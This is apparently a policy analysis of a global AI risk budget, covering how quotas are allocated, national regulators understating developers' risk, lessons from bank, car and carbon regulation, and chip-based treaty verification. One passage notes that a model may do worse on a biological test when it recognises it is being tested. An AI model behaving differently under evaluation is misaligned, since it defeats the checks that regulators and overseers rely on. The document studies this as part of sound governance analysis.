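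National regulators could score their own developers and send only the scores abroad. This would protect secrets better, but it would again let a state favor its own developers, by scoring them leniently.

#### Enforcement against one firm

If X1 breaks its quota and X refuses to stop it, the usual substitute is trade sanctions. Direct allocation has an advantage here because Y and Z could sanction X1 alone, though this is an inference. They could refuse its products and stop selling it chips while still trading with X2 and X3. This would cost everyone less than sanctioning all of X, and X2 might even welcome it.

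X could still treat the sanction as an attack on its industry and retaliate. It could also help X1 get chips through another company. Targeted sanctions would therefore work best against a developer that its own government had stopped protecting.

#### Lobbying the global body

Direct allocation would give developers a single place to lobby. They would lobby over discretionary provisions like the EU's leakage list and Bornstein and Bedi's assistance factor. A rule with no adjustments for individual developers would leave them less to lobby for, and a fixed total would lead them to oppose each other's requests, because a larger share for one would leave less for the others.

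But they would all want a larger B. In the harm model, X counted 40 percent of the worldwide harm when it decided how much risk to permit. A company cares about its customers, staff and reputation, but it probably counts a much smaller fraction, which gives it a stronger incentive to take risks. Developers should therefore have no vote on B, but countries without developers should, because they bear part of the harm and receive none of the quotas.

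### Designs that combine both levels

A treaty could fix national shares and still take away each state's power to divide its share as it likes. The body would apply the common rule separately within each state:

quota of developer j in state i = qᵢ × aⱼ / (sum of activity in state i)

With shares of 50, 35 and 15, this produces the same quotas as the direct rule in the first year. X1 gets 30 units, X2 gets 15 and X3 gets 5. The difference appears when Z1 doubles its activity:

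| State | First year | After Z1 grows, direct rule | After Z1 grows, fixed national shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | 43.5 | 50 |
| Y | 35 | 30.4 | 35 |
| Z | 15 | 26.1 | 15 |

X and Y would find this much easier to sign, and neither could give its favoured developer units that belonged to a smaller domestic rival. Z would object that its successful developer had to buy units from abroad. The treaty could move the shares a tenth of the way towards those under the direct rule each year, which would raise Z's share to about 16 units in the first year after Z1's growth.

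The EU's system after 2013 suggests a second combination. The body could give half of the units to developers by the common rule and let states auction the rest. X would then have 25 units to auction. It could still favour X1 by giving it 10 of these, as Poland could for its power stations, but it would lose about $100 million in revenue, which its finance ministry would notice.

*Taking control* instead proposes a global institution that would set two computing limits and have the sole right to develop systems above the higher one. Between the limits, companies would have to prove to a regulator that their systems were acceptably safe. The regulator could be a national one that the institution had certified. With national regulators, the institution would not need to examine every developer itself, so fewer secrets would cross borders. Miotti would encourage states to join by offering them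 technical expertise and by restricting chip exports to those that stayed out.

Of these combinations, fixed national shares with a common rule for dividing each share seem the most promising for a risk budget. They would keep the total capped, prevent the most obvious favouritism, and require less of states than full direct allocation. But they would not stop X from scoring X1 too leniently.

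## Measuring risk and enforcing quotas through national authorities

A state can effectively raise its firms' quotas without changing any official number if its regulator scores a developer's risk too low. In the earlier example, Z has a national share of 15 units and gives them all to its only developer, Z1. If Z's regulator counts only half of Z1's true risk, Z1 can create 30 units and still appear to meet its quota. The register then shows 100 units worldwide, but the true total is 115.

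More generally, suppose state i records a fraction kᵢ of its developers' true risk and they use their full quotas. Then

true total = Σᵢ qᵢ / kᵢ

A state with a large share can add as much excess risk as a state with a smaller one while undercounting by a smaller percentage. X would add 15 units by counting only 77 percent of its developers' risk. If all three states counted only half of their developers' risk, the true total would be 200 units.

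Under the earlier model of benefits and harms, Z would gain about $60 million a year from the extra 15 units, while other countries would lose $135 million. A fixed total would not prevent this, because the recorded quotas would still add up to 100. This is an inference, since no AI register of this kind exists.

### How much room a regulator has

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* shows how a regulator might calculate a score for cyberattacks. For each kind of attack, the method multiplies three numbers:

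expected harm = attacks per year × chance of success × harm per successful attack

Take ransomware and similar break-ins at large companies. The paper starts from 50,000 attacks a year, with $4 million of harm from each success. It assumes that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add 10 percent more attacks and that 60 percent of these would succeed:

5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

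Nine other kinds of attack bring the total to $67.9 billion. The paper warns that all these inputs are its authors' own priors, meant only to illustrate the method. Changing one assumption at a time moves the total a long way:

| Assumption | Extra harm per year ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Central estimate, with public access | 67.9 |
| Cybercrime without AI costs $100 billion a year, not $500 billion | 13.6 |
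| Cybercrime without AI costs $1 trillion a year | 135.8 |
| AI defences cancel three-quarters of the harm from common, low-skill attacks | 30.7 |
| The developer adds safety filters | 39.3 |
| Only vetted customers have access | 0.32 |
| Anyone can download the model | 135.8 |

Z's regulator needs to lower its risk estimate by only a factor of two, and it could do so without lying by changing the assumption about AI defences. The central estimate makes no allowance for these defences, although according to the paper they are most mature against these common attacks.

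The 60 percent success rate is also uncertain. It comes from a simulated attack on a corporate network, which Mythos Preview completed in 6 of 10 attempts. An earlier evaluation of the same model reported 3 of 10. Multiplying estimates for each stage of an attack gives 8.4 percent, about a seventh of the 60 percent rate, and the paper leaves this gap as an open question.

The uncertainty gets much worse when a regulator converts these figures into units of a risk budget. Most of the $67.9 billion comes from large numbers of small crimes, whereas the budget in the example counts single catastrophes. Only two kinds of attack in the model cause more than a billion dollars of harm on average: disruption of critical infrastructure and compromise on a national scale. With the paper's inputs, AI would add

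(60 × 0.02 × 0.002) + (12 × 0.02 × 0.001) = 0.00264

such attacks a year. That is about 2,640 units from one model, or 26 times the example's budget for the whole world. The two success rates at the end of each bracket are little more than placeholders. The paper notes that setting them to zero would not change its headline result in dollars, but it would change the catastrophe score from 2,640 units to none.

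The paper gives no number for biological weapons. Sophisticated attacks are too rare to count, nobody has observed a full one succeed, and the harm is hypothetical. The structure of the calculation is also open to dispute. If an attacker has three independent ways to complete one stage, each with a 10 percent chance, the stage succeeds 27 percent of the time. A regulator who considered only one of them would cut the score by almost two-thirds. Experts could narrow the range, but they have no record of past attacks to test their estimates against, so Z could give Z1 a low biological score and nobody could prove it wrong.

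The companies' own limits would not help much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria. The median score was 18 percent and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. All 12 companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and their policies often used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them.

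The assessment covers written commitments, which may differ from what companies do, and some of the assessors helped write the standard it uses. Even so, a regulator who asked Z1 for its maximum acceptable risk would probably not get a number.

### Counting computing power instead

Regulators could avoid many of these judgements by limiting the computing power developers use for training, as Christoph proposes. Z would then have to hide equipment to cheat, which is harder than choosing a convenient assumption.

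The drawback is that the same training run can lead to very different risks. Training the model in the table takes the same computing power regardless of who can use it, but the estimated harm ranges from $0.32 billion to $135.8 billion depending on whether that is the public, vetted customers or anyone with a download link. The estimate falls below $0.01 billion if only the developer's staff use it.

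The computing that models use after training also matters. In the simulated network attack, giving models ten times as much text to work through improved their results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off.

A fixed limit on computing would also loosen over time, because the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling. Christoph's proposal to require fewer permits from developers with better safeguards would tie the limit more closely to risk. But someone would have to judge those safeguards, and Z's regulator could again judge Z1's too generously.

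Computing power is probably more useful as a cross-check. If Z reported half as much risk per unit of computing power as X and Y did, reviewers would know to check Z's report first. But they could not conclude that Z was cheating, because Z1 might really be safer.

### When two authorities supervise the same banks

Bank supervision provides the best evidence on lenient home authorities, because researchers can compare how two supervisors treat the same bank or loan.

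#### American state banks

State-chartered US banks alternate between state and federal examiners every 12 or 18 months. The law fixes this rotation in advance, so its timing does not depend on whether a bank is in trouble. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used the rotation to compare the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same bank under identical rules.

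Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners partly reversed this by raising ratings more often. The gap was largest for the quality of a bank's management, where examiners have the most discretion. Examiners would probably have even more discretion in scoring AI risk.

States with more lenient regulators had more bank failures. A wider gap between a bank's two examiners also made the bank more likely to fail later. State regulators were more lenient when local unemployment was high and when they lacked money and skilled staff. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the idea that regulators were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

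The comparison of ratings is convincing because of the fixed rotation. The link to bank failures is weaker evidence, since lenient states may differ from strict ones in other ways. The study also covered fairly small banks, with assets below $10 billion, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*. A national AI champion would have far more influence over its government than banks of that size.

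#### Large banks in the euro area

In November 2014 the European Central Bank took over supervision of about 130 banks, mostly those with assets above €30 billion. Smaller banks stayed with their national authorities. *Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) used German loan records to compare large and small banks that had lent to the same company.

The banks in the sample estimated the risk of each loan with their own models, which a supervisor had to approve. The model produces a risk weight, which determines how much capital the bank must hold against the loan. If the risk weight is 50 percent and the capital requirement is 10.5 percent, a €100 million loan requires €5.25 million of capital. A developer that scores itself under a national regulator's supervision would be in much the same position as these banks.

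Under national supervision, the large banks reported risk weights 8.2 percentage points lower than small banks did for the same borrower, even though the large banks lost more on those loans. After the change, the large banks' risk weights rose by about 7 points relative to the small banks', and the gap closed. In the example, a 7-point rise would increase the required capital to almost €6 million.

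National supervisors had not been as generous to banks with heavy losses, so Haselmann and colleagues see this leniency as a bias towards large banks, not an attempt to protect weak ones. The American study suggests a different motive, concern for the local economy. A government could plausibly be lenient with an AI developer for either reason.

Central supervision also had drawbacks. The central supervisor seemed to know less about each bank. The large banks' models became worse at distinguishing good borrowers from bad ones among the less risky loans, and their estimates of default risk bunched more closely together.

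Risky lending also shifted towards the smaller banks that national authorities still supervised. An AI treaty that covered only some developers would risk the same kind of shift.

Other European studies are consistent with this. *Banking supervision, monetary policy and risk-taking* (Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues, 2019) used credit records from 15 registers and found that supranational supervision reduced lending to high-risk firms. *The Single Supervisory Mechanism, Loan Growth vs. Volatility, and Granular Risk Spillovers* (Baum, Ludolph and Tonzer, 2026) links central supervision to steadier loan growth. Neither result shows directly that national authorities had scored risk too low. *Supranational Rules, National Discretion* is more relevant because it examines how national authorities helped banks inflate the capital they reported under a common European rule.

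An error of 7 or 8 percentage points is small compared with Z's halving of Z1's score. But bank supervisors can compare a risk estimate with the number of borrowers who later default. AI regulators have no similar record of catastrophes, so lenient scoring could probably understate risk by much more before anyone noticed.

### Car approval before the Volkswagen case

European car approval shows the danger of letting one country's decision bind the others. Once a national authority had approved a car model, the manufacturer could sell it throughout the EU. Manufacturers chose which authority to apply to and paid for the tests, so a strict authority risked losing business.

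In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that recognised a laboratory test and cut pollution during the test. Germany's vehicle authority had approved many of these cars. American regulators exposed the deception after university researchers measured the cars' emissions on the road.

This is weaker evidence of national favouritism than it seems, because American regulators had also approved the cars and had no reason to favour a German company. The laboratory test was easy to cheat. An independent measurement that any well-equipped outsider could make exposed Volkswagen. In 2018 the EU gave the European Commission the power to test cars and fine manufacturers itself.

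AI tests have a similar weakness. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that a model may do worse on a biological test if it recognises that it is being tested. Its score would then be too low even if nobody at the company intended to cheat.

### Carbon emissions are easier to check

National authorities also enforced the EU carbon market. Researchers could check their work because public records list each plant's emissions and the allowances it handed in. *Policing carbon markets* (Calel, Dechezleprêtre and Venmans, 2023) studied 31 national regulators, which together supervised over 12,000 plants.

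Compliance was high. Excluding the chaotic first year, an average of 1.2 percent of plants were officially non-compliant each year. Under a strict reading of the law, the average was 4 percent. The official figure is lower because regulators accepted late allowances and let plants use surplus ones from earlier years, which the rules did not permit.

Regulators punished companies much less often than the rules required. Calel and colleagues estimate that regulators should have collected at least €13 billion in fines for excess emissions, but could verify only €2.1 billion. Some cases were still in court and some companies had gone bankrupt, so the true gap may be smaller. Regulators said in interviews that they often preferred helping a company comply to fighting it over a fine. This approach may have worked partly because allowances were plentiful, and it might not work under a tight limit.

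Some plants also appear to have misreported their emissions. In many sets of real data, about 30 percent of numbers begin with a 1, and higher first digits are progressively rarer. Invented figures tend to deviate from this pattern, known as Benford's law. When the fine rose from €40 to €100 per tonne in 2008, the deviations in reported emissions grew slightly among small plants, which had looser monitoring rules, and shrank among large ones. This evidence is only suggestive, because the method cannot identify which plants misreported.

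Each plant's report needed approval from an outside auditor, usually one the plant had chosen. Giving regulators the power to appoint or supervise auditors had no clear effect on reporting. Site inspections by the regulator seemed to make reports more honest, but Calel and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from one positive result out of three.

Weak national controls also harmed the whole market. Before a central EU registry replaced the national ones in 2012, anyone could open a trading account in a country with lax identity checks. Denmark's registry had some of the weakest checks and attracted about 45 percent of new accounts during a wave of tax fraud. The fraud cost European taxpayers an estimated €5 billion to €10 billion. This experience suggests that a market in AI risk units would need a central registry from the start.

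Even so, anyone could detect the leniency by comparing a plant's emissions with its allowances and seeing that a fine was missing. But if Z halves Z1's score, the score will match the quota, and there will be no gap for researchers to find.

### What inspectors could check across borders

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for verifying AI treaties, all of which rely on controlling advanced chips. It examines which checks would still work if dangerous AI needed less and less computing power.

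Monitoring known data centres seems feasible. Inspectors could watch the chips with tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun part of the declared work to check that the results match. If doubts remained, they could have the power cut off.

New chips are fairly easy to follow because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre.

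**Hidden chips** are the weak point. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power some 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI has traced only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to specific facilities. It looked only for large sites, and it identified the owners of another large portion without finding the buildings. But hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner.

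If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10,000 of them would take about three days to reach 10^24 operations, the level above which Scher and colleagues would ban training. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s would take about a month.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider only what is technically possible, not whether states would let inspectors in. Their checks also measure chips and computing rather than risk, so inspectors could confirm exactly how much computing Z1 had used and still disagree by a factor of two about its risk.

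Tests of what a model can do are somewhere in between. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes requiring a developer to strengthen its safeguards if its model completes the simulated network attack even once, with the computing budget and number of attempts fixed in advance. Foreign evaluators could repeat such a test, and a yes-or-no result leaves little room for favouritism. But a risk budget needs quantities that can be added up, and a yes-or-no result doesn't provide them.

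Safeguards are the hardest part to check from abroad. To judge whether Z1 keeps criminals away from its model, evaluators would need its records on customer checks, hacked accounts and successful attempts to bypass its filters. According to the paper, no existing body can demand such records to enforce a standard shared by all companies. Claims about safeguards seem to be able to change a score more than almost anything else, since limiting access to vetted customers cuts the estimated harm in the table of cyber estimates by a factor of about 200.

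### Could outsiders correct the scores?

The bank studies support having home and foreign evaluators score each developer together. American state banks had both state and federal oversight in every period until the 1990s, when the two began to alternate. Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision became significantly more lenient after the change. In the euro area, the central supervisor works through teams that include national staff, and large banks reported higher risk when fewer team members came from their home country. A joint team for Z1 should therefore include some evaluators from Z, who know the company best, but not a majority.

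Foreign evaluators may have the opposite bias. X and Y compete with Z, so they would benefit if Z1 received too high a score and had to cut back. Using the median score would limit the effect of this bias. Suppose evaluators from Z, Y and X score Z1 at 15, 30 and 45 units. Both the average and the median are 30. If X's evaluator exaggerates to 90, the average rises to 45 but the median stays at 30.

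The median fails if X and Y both exaggerate. Countries without AI developers would be better judges, because they have no company to protect or promote. But they may have few people qualified to evaluate an advanced model.

Another remedy is blind rescoring, in which the global body would remove the names from a sample of evidence files and send the files to evaluators in other countries. If Z's scores were consistently half the blind scores, the body could double Z's scores. This resembles the German comparison of two banks' estimates for the same borrower, and it would help separate bias from honest disagreement.

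How many files would it take? Suppose two honest scores for the same file typically differ by a factor of four. To show that Z halves its scores, with the usual margin of two standard errors, the body would need about

(2 × ln 4 / ln 2)² = 16 files

If honest scores typically differed by a factor of seven, like the two estimates of cyberattack success, the body would need about 32 files. Z has only one developer, so collecting that many could take years unless the body rescored each model or type of risk separately.

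Blinding would also be difficult with only six developers, since an expert might recognise a model from its test results. Rescoring cannot correct for evidence that Z's regulator left out of the file. The foreign evaluators would have to run some tests themselves, preferably at the developer's site.

These remedies all compare one evaluator with another, so they cannot detect a mistake that every evaluator makes. If all evaluators counted only half of the true risk, the register would show 100 units when the actual total was 200. Blind rescoring would find no bias, and no state would gain an unfair advantage.

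## Would states inflate quotas for their AI champions?

The United States and China host most of the companies that a global AI risk budget would need to limit. Finke (2026) assumes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that American models are about seven months ahead of those from China, the next closest country. The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and China's include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Tencent. France has Mistral, a much smaller company, and few other governments have an AI champion to favour.

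Indirect evidence suggests that a state with an AI champion would probably inflate the champion's quota, because such states already resist much milder limits on their developers. Governments' actions are better evidence of this than their statements, since leaders often aim their speeches about AI at voters or rivals.

### Europe's attempt to spare its own developers

While the EU was negotiating its AI Act, the European Parliament wanted binding rules for foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many uses. In November 2023, a few weeks before the final talks, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing such rules. They proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct, at first without penalties.

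France and Germany each had a company to protect. France had Mistral, which had started in Paris that spring and argued that the law should regulate products rather than the models behind them. Its advisers included Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022. Germany had Aleph Alpha, a developer with several large German companies among its investors. Italy had no developer of similar standing, so the wish to protect a champion cannot explain its position.

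The three governments mostly lost. The law that negotiators agreed on in December 2023 requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model took more than 10^25 computing operations to train, its developer must normally also test it for serious dangers, reduce those dangers and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the law allows fines of up to 3 percent of a developer's worldwide turnover. Developers that release their models openly are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless the model poses a systemic risk. This exemption helped Mistral, which had released its first models openly.

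This is good evidence that governments will try to soften a common rule when it threatens a young national company, but weaker evidence about quotas. The three governments asked for light rules for every developer, including Mistral's American competitors, whereas a quota would let France help Mistral alone. Their attempt also failed, because they needed the Parliament and the other member states to agree. An AI treaty would have no parliament to overrule the United States or China.

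A national champion may also become more tied to foreign companies than its government hopes. In February 2024, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed members of the European Parliament who had heard that Europe needed lighter rules to stay independent of American technology.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

President Trump rejected international limits most clearly on 19 November 2026, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," he said, according to Anews' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). SI stands for superintelligence, his administration's preferred term for AI. In the same speech he called the technology "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed careful management. Mint's *AI development pace debate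 grows* reports that two months earlier he had dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax".

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led much of the AI diplomacy with China, treats the American lead as a safety measure. On 20 November he argued that American labs had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In May he had said he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI at all if China were ahead (The Daily Signal, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

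A government that thinks this way would probably judge a risk budget by whether it preserved the lead, and would demand a large national share from the start. With a fixed total, that demand is hard bargaining rather than quota inflation. But if the other states refused, the government would have a strong reason to get the extra units some other way.

Beijing has been more careful. On 12 September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. In the remarks quoted in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), he did not say that China would refuse to slow down.

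The state-backed newspaper Global Times went further and called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. It had some reason to be suspicious, because Amodei also wanted the United States to keep its lead and tighten its controls on chip exports to China. Beijing could therefore reject his plan without rejecting every possible limit. Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reported in November 2025 that President Xi had proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation that could set governance rules, though he did not offer to limit China's own developers.

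These statements are better evidence about whether a risk budget will exist than about how states would behave under one, because a government that rejects the treaty has no quota to inflate.

### The Diffusion Framework

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, an American export rule, is the closest anyone has come to combining country and company limits for AI. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025, a week before leaving office. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere, with a long list of exceptions. Eighteen close allies faced few restrictions, most other countries faced a cap on chip imports, and China and Russia remained largely shut out.

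The cap was 50,000 chips per country, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls*, and a government could double it through an agreement with the United States. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count toward the cap.

The cap applied only to buyers without special approval. A company that met American security standards could become a "validated end user" and receive its own allowance. According to the White House's summary of the rule, an approved company based in a capped country could buy up to 320,000 chips over two years. An approved American or allied company could place up to 7 percent of its worldwide AI computing power in any one capped country.

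These limits did not add up the way they would under two-level allocation. If a country used its full cap and had two approved companies of its own at their maximum, it would have

50,000 + 2 × 320,000 = 690,000 chips

or almost 14 times its cap. There was no worldwide total either, and American developers could buy as many chips as they liked at home. The Framework therefore protected the American lead more than it limited AI. It is also an imperfect precedent because it counted chips and not risk, and because one exporting country imposed it on the rest without a treaty.

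The National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) reports that many in the US technology industry warned the rule would harm American companies. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, publicly called it misguided. The rule counted only ten of the EU's 27 members among the close allies, and the European Commission objected to the limits on the others. Poland, one of the capped countries, also protested, and had earlier fought the Commission over its carbon allowances.

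On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the AI diffusion rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that the government told officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement.

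The reversal surprised some experts. In January the law firm Gibson Dunn had advised companies to prepare for the rule, in a client note titled *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), because it expected the concerns behind the rule to keep motivating Trump's officials. The firm was half right, since the new administration announced other chip controls on the day it dropped the country caps.

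For a risk budget, the doubling provision is the most worrying part of the Framework. Each government could have negotiated a higher limit alone with Washington, and each deal would have raised the worldwide number of chips without taking any from another country. This suggests that a global risk budget would probably grow in the same way if a global body let states apply for more units one at a time.

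### What the two governments have done

#### American rules at home

The federal government has worked hard to stop US states from regulating AI developers. An executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband funding.

In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Doug Fiefia, a fellow Republican, and called the bill "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill would have required developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a state House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Fiefia plans to introduce it again.

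Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both challenged Colorado's AI law in court. Colorado replaced the law with a milder one in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The report of a federal suit is hard to reconcile with AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, which said in June that the White House had given no sign of going to court over a state's AI law.

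Interventions like the White House's against Utah's bill are stronger evidence than speeches. The bill would have required some paperwork from developers, whereas a risk quota could force them to postpone a model worth billions of dollars. An administration that intervenes against the paperwork would probably be generous with the quota too. The White House may instead be objecting to 50 different sets of rules and be willing to accept a single national one, but the national standard it asked Congress for in March 2026 was also supposed to be "minimally burdensome".

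#### Chips for China

Nvidia is the best recent example of what a champion can obtain from its government. After months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the US administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. That is more than 17 times the cap the Diffusion Framework had set for a country such as Poland, though the chips are not all equally powerful.

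None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later halted H200 shipments to China. In November 2026 the department also closed a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. By then Congress was pressing for tighter controls, after a scandal over possible Chinese espionage had led Huang to resign. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump and Vice President Vance lobbied the directors.

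Nvidia's case is only partly comparable, because it sells chips and would need few risk units. But the case suggests that rivalry with China doesn't always decide American policy. The administration relaxed a limit for a favoured company even though Chinese AI developers would have been the main beneficiaries apart from Nvidia.

#### China's control of its developers

Beijing also supports its AI companies, but it supervises them closely. Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори*, a Bulgarian account that draws on Bloomberg, lists Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the companies Beijing backs. According to the account, China's leadership treats security at home and competition abroad as separate matters and is unwilling to accept outside limits on development. China's internet regulator has updated its AI safety guidelines to cover the possibility that humans lose control of AI.

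China could probably hold its developers to a quota more easily than the United States could, if it wanted to. Its control over them would also make it easier to understate their risk, because a Chinese evaluator who disagreed with the official score would have few safe ways to say so publicly.

### Evidence of restraint

#### State laws

Several American states have passed binding laws despite the federal pressure. Illinois enacted Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Earlier laws in California and New York require developers of large models to have plans for preventing catastrophes, and the Illinois law adds a yearly independent audit (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). The bill passed almost unanimously, with votes from both Republicans and Democrats.

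Illinois is a fairly easy test, though, because none of the leading developers is based there, so the state shares the danger and gives up little by regulating. California is better evidence, because it passed its law even though OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based there. But neither law limits how much risk a developer may create. According to AP, the Illinois auditor checks whether developers comply with their own policies, so a developer with a lax policy could pass.

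Congress has also been less protective than the White House. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and Lau and colleagues think AI oversight will be one of their priorities. American policy could therefore change a lot in 2027, which is encouraging for anyone who wants limits. But a treaty would have to survive many such changes, and the Diffusion Framework lasted only four months.

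#### Talks between the United States and China

A summit between the United States and China in September 2026 ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). Late that night, the White House announced in a fact sheet that the two governments had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report.

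Bessent expected the US and China to exchange by November their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), which quotes him. This could help prepare for a risk budget, because governments using the same tests will find it harder to defend very different scores. He also reported that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in major military decisions. But VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, found no mention of this in any written statement after the talks.

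The dialogue is real cooperation, but so far it hasn't required either side to give up any capability. It is much easier for a government to warn a rival about an accident than to tell its own developer to stop.

#### Developers who want to slow down

A government has less reason to inflate quotas if its AI champions are asking for limits. Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported Amodei's call for a slower pace. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that humanity might lose control of AI.

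Developers' support for a slowdown is weak evidence that they would accept small quotas, because they want everyone to slow down together. Anthropic could sincerely support a low global budget and still ask for a larger share of it. The support also comes mostly from American developers. Kanchwala (2026), in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, reports that Chinese AI experts rejected these calls and wanted innovation to continue alongside safety measures. American developers might change their minds if their Chinese competitors started to catch up.

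#### The harm to a large state

A large country suffers more of the harm from its own leniency than a small one. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people and roughly a quarter of its economic output, while China has around 17 percent of each. In the earlier incentive model, a state that bore a quarter of the harm would permit 1.75 times its correct share of risk, and one that bore 4 percent would permit 1.96 times. The size of the two leading powers therefore reduces their incentive to inflate quotas only modestly, and by less if harm is measured in lives rather than money.

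### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement on AI safety. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments at length. Each company is to

1. monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release
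2. give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works
3. have an outside auditor or evaluator assess the same controls
4. put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing them.

Supporters of a risk budget may welcome parts of this. The administration endorsed the idea that developers should not be the only judges of their own safety, and the text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law later. Audit reports could also help a global body, if it were allowed to see them. A national regulator that gave a developer a low risk score would struggle to defend that score if an audit had found serious weaknesses.

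However, the accord sets no limit on risk and creates no new legal duties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it has no common auditor or single testing method, and that the companies are to work out the standards among themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "police yourselves". A state that ran its quotas this way would let each developer choose who assessed it.

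It is also unclear whether the accord is a first step towards regulation or a way to avoid it. A fair test is whether the White House supports binding audits in the FRONTIER Act, a House of Representatives bill for developers of the largest models. The bill's first version would have blocked new state rules on audits, transparency and incident reporting, but Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws survive. If the White House supported binding audits in the bill, the accord would look like a sincere first step. Until then, it is weak evidence of restraint. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord's audits and board oversight as voluntary.

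### How AI differs from the EU's industries in 2005

Quota inflation could be more or less severe for AI than it was in the EU's carbon market, depending on how much the conditions differ. The last column of the table is an inference.

| | EU carbon market, 2005 | AI, late 2026 | Effect on inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | About 11,000 plants | Around a dozen leading developers | Less likely by accident, more likely on purpose |
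| Measurability | Verified tonnes | Disputed estimates of risk | Much more likely |
| Military value | Low for most plants | High | More likely |
| Rivalry between states | Economic competition within a union | Competition for technological and military power | More likely, but rivals watch each other |
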